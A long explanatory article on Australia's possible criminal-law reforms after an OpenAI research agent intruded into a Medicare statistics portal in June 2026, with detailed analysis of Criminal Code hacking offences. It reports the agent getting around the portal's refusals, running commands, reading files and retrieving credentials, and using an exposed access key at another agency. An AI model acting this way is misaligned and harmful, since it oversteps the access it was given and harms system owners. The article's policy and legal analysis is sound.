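# Australia's plan to reform criminal law on AI after the OpenAI Medicare breach

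## The June 2026 incident and the legal terms needed to discuss it

In June 2026, an AI system belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September, told the public two weeks later and ordered a review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is that officials consider options for reforming the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence.

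Australia has promised to examine new criminal offences for AI but has not yet written any. The government released the review's recommendations but withheld its findings and the report itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The incident-reporting rules in the same package are also only under consideration, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no new duties.

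According to OpenAI, nobody at the company decided to break into anything. OpenAI gave a machine a research question, and the machine took steps that the company had not authorised. This is the problem behind the promised reform, because criminal law mostly punishes people for what they did and what they had in mind when they did it. Whether anyone is criminally liable therefore depends largely on the details of what happened in June and on the meaning of a few legal terms.

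An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as using websites and running code, with little or no human direction at each step. The developer is the company that builds and trains the AI model, and the operator is the person or company that sets the agent to work. A bank that licenses an agent to handle customer complaints is an operator but not a developer. OpenAI was both in the June incident, which makes it simpler than many cases a new law would have to cover.

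### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions on many subjects. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one question in June was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model given this question was experimental and for internal use only, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had difficulty getting the figures.

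Accounts date the incident to either 18 or 19 June 2026 because of the time difference between the United States and Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December and based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most reports use the US date, 18 June. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal body that publishes health statistics. It then went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers and academics use to draw reports from aggregated data. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the portal.

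The agent seems to have started by sending the portal ordinary requests for statistics, and the portal refused some of them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent got around "blocks" that were telling it no, and his deputy, Richard Marles, described it as jumping the fence, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026).

In its first email to Services Australia, quoted in the tabled-documents story, OpenAI wrote that the model had got the server to run commands by submitting them through the portal's public interface for reports, and that it had done so without a private login. The model used this to read parts of internal program files and settings and to get a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. This file is the best-documented example of the "writing" that Albanese complained about.

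OpenAI has since expanded its description of what the model took. When the story broke in September, a company spokesperson mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The email of 10 September had reported no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said in its public statement that the model had retrieved credentials and also reviewed source code. The company maintains that the model did all of this in pursuit of the figure on skin medicines.

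No account so far includes personal details. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's review to date had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed, and that Albanese said there was no sign of this or of a wider compromise of the Services Australia network. These statements are reassuring, but as of early October nobody outside the company and the government had confirmed them. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which looks fair on the known facts because the portal was an old system holding non-sensitive data.

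### Whether it was a hack at all

Some security researchers doubted the government's story from the start. The day after the disclosure, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on a review of archived copies of the portal's code. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, and a script on the site routed anyone querying the statistics service to an entry point that needed no credentials. On this reading, the agent may just have followed the route the site gave every visitor. The internal file names could have come from the same public script. The files "written" to the server could have been chart images, which the portal had been generating in a temporary folder since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, the former chief executive of Britain's National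 Cyber Security Centre, told the outlet it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

Parts of that theory now look weak because it was published before OpenAI's fuller account, which is hard to reconcile with innocent browsing. The test file that the model created and then read back was not a chart image. The guest entrance may explain how the model got in without a password, but not, by itself, how it came to run commands on the server and collect credentials. The tabled documents also show that on 15 September Services Australia's own security staff, with help from penetration testers (people employed to attack a system to find its weak points), confirmed that a vulnerability existed.

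Some doubt remains about the agent's technique. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by early October, so outsiders could not check how it was done.

Legally, permission matters more than the sophistication of the method. Two separate permissions are relevant here, the website owner's permission to enter a part of the system and OpenAI's permission for its own model to act as it did. OpenAI has conceded that both were missing. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and later described the actions on the Medicare portal as ones it had not authorised. The apology is not a legal finding, but it means that OpenAI is not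 publicly claiming its models were free to enter.

### The three other government systems

Albanese also announced that OpenAI's models may have interacted with the websites of Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early accounts differed on how serious this was. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) described three other systems in its headline as "potentially compromised". Marles said on the same day that the interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

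Neither description holds up well against the account that OpenAI gave a few days later, which took the agencies one at a time.

At the New South Wales crime bureau, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies the credentials a browser needs. The system returned parts of the statistics site that few visitors see, including application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata. It returned no crime records of individuals.

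In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key to the reporting system of the state's health information agency. They used it to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's access policies.

The material that agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. Separate attempts to bypass access controls there failed, and OpenAI reports no compromise of the system. The attempts fit with findings by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Martin reports that Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to probing of the institute and two American sites in May and June, using recognised attack techniques, while the agents were working on mundane data-retrieval tasks.

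"Accessed" is therefore the right word for all three, and nothing published since supports "compromised". But "entirely normal" is too favourable a description. Most website owners would want to know if an agent had found and used a stray key, or had tried and failed to get past an access control. A new offence would also have to either cover such conduct or exclude it.

### Who knew what, and when

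OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion when it happened. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, which led the company to review its models' earlier activity. The review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. By 12 August, Australian time, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident internally.

Australia heard nothing for four weeks. Then, at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address that collects security tip-offs from the public. The five-paragraph email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it was sent.

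The government's internal response was also slow. After the weekend, the agency's security team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and its chief information security officer gave other technology executives a first warning. On Tuesday 15 September, the team confirmed the vulnerability and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute only heard about it nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

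Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles says Altman did not mention the incident. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, Australian time, at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. He had already told Altman he was disappointed. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. He announced the urgent review and a forensic investigation, and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

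The usual figure for the delay, 84 days from 18 June to 10 September, combines two different failures. For roughly eight weeks, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew what OpenAI's agent had done. For the next four weeks, OpenAI knew and did not disclose it. Ax Sharma, head of research at the firm Manifold Security, told Coker that the slow detection was the bigger lesson. He said that if one of the best-resourced AI companies cannot see its agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they cannot either. A law aimed at prompt reporting would have dealt only with the last four weeks. Addressing the first eight would require a duty to monitor what an agent is doing, which is a different and more expensive requirement.

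OpenAI says it stayed silent because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the Prime Minister went public. OpenAI says it told the institute last because the access looked consistent with public use and fell below its disclosure thresholds. At that stage, a private company's own thresholds determined what an Australian agency learned about attempts on its website.

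With its apology of 28 September (the 29th in Australia), OpenAI said it had tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring in its research. It promised to set up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting practices before the end of the year, and offered credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported.

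### Physical elements and fault elements

Most of the relevant law is in the Criminal Code, the schedule to Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995. The Code contains the main federal offences and the general rules about what makes someone guilty of one. Under those rules, a prosecutor must prove each part of an offence.

A physical element is the conduct, result or circumstance that an offence requires. When someone steals a bicycle, taking it is the conduct, and another person's ownership of it is a circumstance. A result is something the conduct causes, such as a broken window.

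A fault element is the state of mind or standard of carelessness that goes with a physical element. The Code has four.

| Fault element | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person means to do the act or bring about the result, or is aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. | A man throws a stone at a window because he wants to break it. |
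| Knowledge | The person is aware that a circumstance exists, or that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. | A woman buys a bicycle after the seller tells her that he stole it. |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it, although what they know makes the risk unjustifiable. | A roofer sees people on the footpath below and throws tiles down anyway. |
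| Negligence | The person falls so far short of reasonable care, and the risk is so high, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment. | A childminder leaves a toddler alone beside a full swimming pool and never thinks of the danger. |

Intention, knowledge and recklessness depend on what was in a person's mind, but negligence does not. The childminder is at fault because the danger never occurred to her, and the court compares her conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Criminal negligence requires a much more serious lapse than an ordinary lawsuit over carelessness, where a modest one can be enough to make someone pay compensation.

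If an offence does not specify a fault element, the Code requires intention for conduct and recklessness for a circumstance or result. Proof of intention or knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. Parliament can remove the fault element, and does so for some offences. Speeding works similarly under state law, where a driver doing 70 in a 60 zone commits the offence whether or not she has looked at the speedometer.

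The physical elements of the June incident are fairly easy to describe, but the fault elements are more difficult. Instructions went to a server (conduct), the server returned internal files (a result), and nobody entitled to permit this had done so (a circumstance). OpenAI's staff certainly meant to run the model and to give it a question about skin medicines. According to the company, they did not mean it to enter the server and did not know until August that it had. Whether anyone was reckless is less clear, because that depends on what people at OpenAI understood in June about how such a model might behave on the open internet when a website blocked it.

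### Criminal and civil penalties

A civil penalty is a payment that a court orders for breaking a regulatory rule, without a criminal conviction. For example, a phone company that advertises a price it does not honour may have to pay a civil penalty. By contrast, a shopkeeper who burns down his shop for the insurance faces a criminal charge and perhaps prison.

Criminal cases are also harder to win than civil penalty cases. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator seeking a civil penalty need only show that the breach more likely than not occurred, and often doesn't have to prove any state of mind. Civil penalties against large companies can reach many millions of dollars, so the size of a penalty does not reliably show whether a case was civil or criminal. Criminal law adds a conviction and, for individuals, possible imprisonment.

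## What the government committed to in November 2026

On Tuesday 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced a new AI law and released the recommendations of its review into the OpenAI incident. Much of the coverage didn't distinguish between the two, but the government committed much more firmly to the law. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Albanese said the government would legislate safety and security standards for frontier AI companies, its term for developers of the most technologically advanced AI models, and set up a regulator to enforce them. The possible new criminal offences come from the review, and the government promised only to consider them.

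### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which coordinates policy across the federal government, led the review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, named four partners: Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The government's November list also included the Office of AI, a new unit in PM&C (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government was reviewing itself, and Services Australia helped carry out the review although its own portal and slow response were at issue. The review took less than seven weeks.

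One of the five subjects PM&C gave the reviewers was how well the existing framework deterred AI-driven cyber incidents, including whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were good enough. But neither the Attorney-General's Department, which advises the government on federal criminal law, nor the Australian Federal Police is among the named participants. That may be why the reviewers referred the question to them instead of proposing a finished offence.

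Albanese suggested that national security was the reason for withholding the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is easy to believe for a description of weak points in government networks, which would help an attacker, but less obvious for an opinion on whether the Criminal Code is adequate. Marles did tell journalists that the report concluded Australia's cyber defences are "really good", but outsiders have no such summary of its conclusions on criminal law. The reviewers may have decided that existing offences do not cover an intrusion by an AI agent, or they may only have been unsure. Recommendation 8, on criminal law, is consistent with both.

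Several other recommendations concern the government's own systems. EconoTimes mentions AI training for agency staff and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Under recommendation 3, the government should consider requiring AI companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. Under recommendation 4, it should consider protecting developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. This protection would be modelled on the existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber attack.

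Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to disclose what its agent did, but strong protection for companies that disclose could make prosecution harder. Officials will have to decide which disclosures a prosecutor could use.

### Recommendation 8, phrase by phrase

Under recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department must consider options for reforming the criminal law to improve AI safety, and must consult the Australian Federal Police (AFP), the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. Bot Mutiny and Information Age both report that the recommendation includes two options. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", meaning very serious breaches of the planned AI rules. The other is a standalone "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model caused harm and the company that developed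 it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

The department is a sensible choice because it handles changes to the Criminal Code. The AFP would probably have to investigate any new offence, and Home Affairs deals with cyber security. Everyone named is part of the government. The department may well consult companies, academics and the public too, but the recommendation, as Bot Mutiny reports it, does not require this.

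The most important phrase, "consider options", does not require the department to draft or even recommend an offence. A memo setting out the choices for ministers would be enough, and one of those choices could be to leave the law unchanged.

The two options are also only examples, since the department's work is to *include* exploring them. Neither would change the existing hacking offences or the rules of attribution, under which the law treats the acts and states of mind of people in a company as the company's own. Officials might conclude that amending those offences or rules is simpler than creating a new offence, and the recommendation would allow that.

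The two options are joined by "and/or", so officials can explore both or just one. On a strict reading, the government has not even promised to examine a failure-to-prevent offence, the idea that attracted the most attention. A department that looked only at penalties for breaking the AI rules would have done what the reviewers recommended. In practice, it would be odd to ignore the other option after so much publicity.

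"Egregious" describes how bad something looks and does not correspond to any of the four fault elements in the Criminal Code. Before putting the word into a statute, drafters would have to decide whether an egregious breach is one that is deliberate, reckless, repeated or has terrible results. Their choice could determine whether the term covers a company that knowingly ignored a safety rule for a week without harming anyone, or one that broke the same rule by accident and caused a disaster.

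Parliament could create a standalone offence at any time by amending the Criminal Code. An offence based on regulatory non-compliance has to wait for the new AI law, or arrive with it, because the AI rules do not exist yet.

### What ministers and headlines made of it

Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cybersecurity, made the most quoted statement on criminal law. He told the press conference on 10 November that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

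Burke was adapting an old excuse about guns. Suppose a man points a gun at a friend as a joke, believing it to be empty, and shoots him. He did not intend to hurt anyone, and if it never crossed his mind that the gun might be loaded, he was not reckless either, though a jury might still find him criminally negligent. Applied to AI, the remark means that a company should not escape liability because it did not know what its system could do. This view about fault elements goes further than recommendation 8. Under a reasonable-steps test, a careless company could not rely on the excuse, but a company that had taken every sensible precaution would have a good answer to the charge if its model still did something nobody foresaw. Burke said there should "never" be such an argument, but he was speaking at a press conference, and it would be a mistake to treat his remark as an instruction to drafters.

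Burke also said the government had to make sure the criminal law was "up to date" for how the technology can act. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Albanese said the law needed to "get ahead of" a fast-changing world and, in some cases, catch up with it. Both men spoke as if the present law falls short, but neither is quoted naming an offence that had failed or explaining what a new one would contain. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly, according to the Guardian's report as relayed by Bot Mutiny. A precise answer would have been difficult without a draft of those laws.

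Burke was the minister speaking, but his department is not in charge of the work. It is one of those that the Attorney-General's Department has to consult.

The government described the incident more harshly in November than it had in September. In September, PM&C wrote of a non-public model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task", meaning activity at odds with what its developer wanted. In the press release of 10 November, Albanese and three ministers wrote of "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites". Yet Albanese told reporters the same day that the direct implications had been minor, and that the worry was what a similar incident might do elsewhere. His case for new law therefore depends more on possible future incidents than on the one in June.

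Some coverage went further than the recommendation. Information Age first reported that the government planned to "update criminal laws" and used the subheading "criminal law overhaul", but later quoted the actual wording, "consider options". Dynamic Business's headline said Australia could become the first country to "criminalise AI companies that cause harm", omitting the requirement that the company failed to take reasonable steps. The article itself said only that the government was considering an offence. It also called the offence a world first but did not compare it with other countries' laws, so that claim needs better evidence.

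Xinhua stayed closer to the text, reporting that the government would consider criminal penalties, but it mentioned only those for regulatory breaches. Readers of Xinhua and readers of Dynamic Business could reasonably have disagreed about which new crime Australia was considering.

### What acceptance requires

The government said it "accepts the recommendations and has commenced work to implement them". Implementing recommendation 8 only requires the government to consider the question, so the statement is true of that recommendation once officials have started to do so.

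The government's acceptance is a political commitment that a court would not enforce and a later government could abandon. A federal offence exists only if an Act of parliament creates or authorises it, so Australia's criminal law did not change between 9 and 11 November.

The government could also keep its promise in full without changing the law. This would happen if the Attorney-General's Department reported next year that the existing offences are adequate and ministers agreed, or if the department recommended a new offence and the cabinet rejected it.

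Still, acceptance makes a named department responsible for the question, so senators can ask its officials about progress at estimates hearings, where the Senate regularly examines government spending and administration. Burke's remarks add to the pressure, because ministers would find it embarrassing to conclude that the existing law was adequate after he told the country that nobody should be able to plead ignorance.

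The reviewers made at least one other recommendation to consider an issue in the November package firmer by setting a deadline. The agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, and they must report their findings by the end of 2026. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Information Age gives a deadline for recommendation 8.

Recommendation 3, on incident reporting, also uses only the word "consider", but Albanese went further the same day by saying that the planned standards would require companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents. (According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian reported more cautiously that the government "would consider" this and the other planned duties.) Albanese announced no equivalent step on criminal law, most likely because ministers had decided on a regulator but not on what conduct to make a crime.

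### The timetable

The government was planning an AI law before it heard about the Medicare breach. Albanese had announced national AI standards two months earlier, in a July speech at the University of Sydney. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the Office of AI would draft the standards and that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. It focused mainly on the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creative workers whose material AI companies use. In September, PM&C wrote that the rapid review would help inform the standards, which linked the response to the OpenAI incident to the law already in preparation.

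The November reports do not repeat the earlier date of early 2027, though that may still be the plan. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters reported on 10 November that the government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) said the same day that the government had not set a date.

Whether that legislation will include criminal provisions is unsettled. Reuters described the mandatory protections for AI safety as part of it, but did not say the same of the options in recommendation 8. Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still called the criminal-law changes "possible". On 23 November, Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026), in the Australian legal magazine Lawyers Weekly, treated who should be legally responsible when AI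 goes wrong as an open question.

The two options would probably take different routes through parliament. Criminal penalties for breaking the AI rules fit best in the law that contains those rules, so the Attorney-General's Department would need to decide on them before the Office of AI finishes its draft. If the department is late, parliament could pass the AI law with only civil penalties and add criminal ones later. A failure-to-prevent offence could go into a separate bill on its own schedule, but such bills can be slow. Australia's existing offence of this type, for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials, first went to parliament in 2017 and did not become law until 2024.

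## Whether existing hacking offences cover an intrusion by an AI agent

Australia's existing hacking offences cover a person who uses an AI agent to break into a computer. They probably do not cover a person or company whose agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. Each offence requires proof that someone knew the intrusion was unauthorised or intended a crime, and even extreme carelessness does not meet that requirement. Officials could respond to recommendation 8 by concluding that Australia already has the offences it needs, but that is probably true only for deliberate intrusions.

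The federal hacking offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added through the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, long before an AI agent could be given a research question and left to decide how to answer it. The version in force on the day of the Medicare intrusion was the compilation of 14 March 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, *Criminal Code Act 1995*, 2026). The Register now lists a newer compilation, dated 30 June, but a court would normally apply the law as it stood when the intrusion happened.

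### Section 478.1 and its definitions

The offence closest to the Medicare facts is section 478.1, which covers unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The prosecution has to prove five things:

- The defendant caused access to data, or a modification of it.
- The data was "restricted data".
- The access or modification was unauthorised.
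- The defendant intended to cause the access or modification.
- The defendant knew it was unauthorised.

Causation, restriction and lack of authority are physical elements. Intention and knowledge are fault elements.

"Access" includes displaying data or outputting it in any other way, copying or moving it, and, if the data is a program, running it. "Modification" means altering data, removing it or adding to it. The access or modification must result from a computer's operation, so taking a printout from a desk is not covered.

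"Restricted data" is data held in a computer, where "an access control system associated with a function of the computer" restricts access to it. An older summary from the Parliament of Australia describes the offence in section 478.1 as hacking password-protected data, which is too narrow because a password is only one kind of access control. File permissions that let only an administrator open certain folders are arguably another. Part 10.7 does not define "access control system" or require the system to work well. The summary also mentions a link to the federal government, such as data held in a Commonwealth computer. The 2026 text has no such requirement, so section 478.1 protects restricted data on a private business's computer, such as a customer list, as well as on a Medicare server.

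Access by a person is "unauthorised" if that person is not entitled to cause it. An ulterior purpose alone does not make access unauthorised. A journalist who uses a public statistics page hoping to embarrass a minister has done nothing unauthorised, and neither has a company that uses it to train a model, unless they go beyond what the page's owner lets visitors do.

The meaning of "causes" matters most for AI agents, because what a human did is always separate from what the machine then did. Under Part 10.7, a person causes unauthorised access if "the person's conduct substantially contributes to it". The person need not take the last step or be the only cause. For example, an office worker who gives a friend his password could have contributed substantially to the access if the friend uses it to read confidential files. Part 10.7 gives no test for when a contribution is substantial.

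Under this broad rule on causation, the prosecution must still prove that the office worker intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If he thought his friend had permission to see the files, he has a good defence.

Section 478.1 does not specify a fault element for the requirement that the data be restricted, so recklessness is probably enough under the Code's default rules. If a defendant meant to open some files, knew he had no right to and was aware of a substantial risk that they were behind an access control, it would probably be no defence that he wasn't certain they were. But the defendant must still intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough for either.

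### The other computer offences

Sections 477.1 to 477.3 cover what the Code calls serious computer offences, and sections 478.2 to 478.4 cover several lesser ones. None of these offences has to involve restricted data.

| Section | What the person does | State of mind named in the section | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477.1 | Causes unauthorised access to data, modification of data or impairment of electronic communication | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends to use it to commit or help a serious offence | The same as for the serious offence |
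| 477.2 | Causes unauthorised modification of data | Knows it is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation | 10 years in prison |
| 477.3 | Causes unauthorised impairment of electronic communication | Knows it is unauthorised | 10 years in prison |
| 478.1 | Causes unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data | Intends to cause it, and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years in prison |
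| 478.2 | Causes unauthorised impairment of data on a disk, card or other storage device | Intends to cause it, and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years in prison |
| 478.3 and 478.4 | Possesses, controls, produces, supplies or obtains data | Intends the data for use in an offence under sections 477.1 to 477.3 | 3 years in prison |

Section 477.1 covers hacking with intent to commit a "serious offence", which is one that carries at least five years in prison. Someone who breaks into a bank's system to commit a major fraud could therefore face the maximum penalty for the fraud. The prosecution does not have to show that the hacker knew the planned act was a crime, or even that the crime was possible.

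Section 477.3 mainly covers attacks that flood a server with traffic until it cannot respond. Section 477.2 is the usual charge for spreading a computer virus, and it is the only one of these offences that expressly includes recklessness. If a man plants a program on a hospital's server, knowing he has no right to and reckless about whether it will scramble patient records, he is guilty even if the records survive, because the offence does not require actual impairment.

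Sections 478.3 and 478.4 could apply to AI in unusual cases, because a trained model is stored as data. Someone who built or sold a model intending criminals to use it for virus attacks might commit an offence before any attack took place. A company that built a general-purpose agent and only feared that it might be used this way would lack the necessary intention.

### The Medicare facts under section 478.1

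Access to the Medicare portal's data is easy to show. According to the email Information Age quoted, the model read program files, settings and a file list, all of which were output from the server. It also added a small test file to the data there, which counts as a modification. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, described the agent as having "high-level access" to write files. That phrase suggests more control of the server than one test file proves, but the offence does not depend on what else the agent could have done.

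It is less certain whether the data was restricted, and the answer may differ from file to file. The aggregate statistics were open to any guest. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files, but a non-public file is not necessarily restricted in the legal sense, because its owner may have left it unpublished but where anyone could open it. The prosecution would need to identify the control meant to keep visitors out of the program files, settings and credentials.

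The prosecution would probably point to the server's file permissions and to a reporting interface that was meant to return only reports. The vulnerability that Services Australia confirmed in September helps this argument, since it suggests the agent got past a barrier. The defence would point to the guest access and to OpenAI's statement that the model needed no private account or password. It could also argue that an interface is not an "access control system" just because it has no button for reading program files. Neither side can settle this from public documents, because the agent's logs and the server's configuration remain unpublished.

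The prosecution seems to have the better case on the source code and credentials. An ordinary visitor could not see them, and the model could reach such material only by making the server carry out instructions.

A similar distinction applies to two of the other systems. The exposed access key that OpenAI's agents used in Victoria is good evidence that access was restricted. The New South Wales crime bureau's public tool gave a key to every visitor's browser, so it is harder to say that the key restricted anyone. State hacking laws could also be relevant there, since Part 10.7 leaves them in force alongside the federal offences.

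OpenAI's access to the non-public parts of the Medicare portal appears to have been unauthorised. The company has conceded this, and nobody has produced a permission from Services Australia. The test in the Code is whether a person was entitled to cause the access, and an AI agent is not a person. But this does not help OpenAI much, because the test then applies to the company or its staff, and there is no sign that they were entitled to cause the server to release its program files.

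OpenAI ran the model, gave it the research question and let it reach the internet, and the intrusion would not have happened without those steps. A court could well find that they contributed substantially to it, especially since the model ran without full safeguards. The defence would argue that asking about spending on skin medicines is too remote from an attack on a server to count as its cause. It might add that the portal's vulnerability also contributed, although the Code does not require a single cause.

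Here the agent's lack of legal personality may help the prosecution. Courts often treat another person's free and deliberate choice as breaking the link between a defendant's act and its result. No other person's choice came between OpenAI's decision to run the model and the intrusion.

It is still unclear whose conduct would count. The public record does not show whether an employee wrote the skin-medicine question or software generated it along with many others, nor who approved the internet connection. If the company were charged instead of an individual, the prosecution would also have to use the rules of attribution.

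The case is much weaker on intention. OpenAI's spokesperson described the models' conduct as "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). A suspect's own statement does not settle the question, and investigators would want to see the full instructions. These may have covered how persistent the agent should be or what to do when a website refused its requests. An instruction to obtain the figures by any available means would be much more incriminating than one to stop at the first refusal. So far, no published document contains an instruction to enter a restricted system.

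Knowledge is even harder to prove. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion only in August, and knowledge gained then cannot establish the state of mind that section 478.1 requires for conduct in June. The case would be different if someone at OpenAI had watched the agent in June, seen the portal refuse it and let it continue, but no account suggests that anyone did. The logs might contain model output that mentions a block, but that output would be evidence of a human's knowledge only if a human had read it at the time.

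The other offences don't cover the intrusion either. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI planned a serious crime, as section 477.1 requires, or that the agent impaired the portal's communications under section 477.3. The test file might count as a modification under section 477.2, but the prosecution would again have to show that a person knew it was unauthorised. It would also have to show that the person was aware of a substantial risk that the file would impair the server's data, which would be hard to prove for one small file.

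So the public evidence supports most of the physical elements of section 478.1 and neither of the fault elements it names.

### Hattie's objection and the argument from recklessness

Blaine Hattie, principal at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, reached a similar view within days of the disclosure. He told Information Age that he could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but gave unauthorised access to restricted data as an example of a relevant offence. He said AI agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality and so cannot legally hold intent or knowledge. Prosecutors must instead prove that the person or company that deployed it had the required intent or knowledge. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the agent acts in ways its operator "did not direct or foresee".

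The text of section 478.1 supports him. However, his argument is about agents that surprise their operators, and an operator can foresee a risk without directing the agent. Someone who releases an agent knowing that it may break into computers is risking other people's property. Criminal law treats taking such a risk without justification as recklessness, so the operator might be reckless.

The American law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) made a similar argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It said that a company that disables an AI model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks could face liability under a recklessness provision in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law.

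*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) argues that even the American offences aimed at carelessness require intentional access, followed by reckless or accidental damage. Voss is a software developer, not a lawyer, but the wording of the Act supports this reading. A company that never meant its agent to enter Hugging Face does not meet the requirement of intentional access.

Section 477.2 of the Australian Code has the same difficulty. It requires a person to know that a modification of data is unauthorised, although recklessness about the resulting corruption is enough. A shopkeeper would meet that test if he used an agent to change one price in a competitor's stock system, knowing he had no right to, and took the chance that the change would corrupt the rest of the system. But suppose a company sends an agent to collect competitors' prices, aware of a substantial risk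 that it will tamper with somebody's website, and the agent does so. Even if the company was reckless, section 477.2 does not apply, because the company did not know of any unauthorised modification.

The recklessness argument therefore helps a prosecutor prove the damage element of section 477.2 and probably the restricted status of the data in section 478.1. It does not help prove the knowledge that sections 477.1 to 478.2 all require, or the criminal purpose in sections 478.3 and 478.4, so it does not defeat Hattie's conclusion for any offence in Part 10.7.

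A prosecutor might do better by arguing that the operator knew the agent would break in, not just that it might. Under the Code, being aware that a result will ordinarily follow counts as intention or knowledge. If a company's tests showed an agent forcing its way past a login page in 95 runs out of 100, and the company then sent it to a site with the same kind of page, a denial that it knew the agent would break in would be hard to believe.

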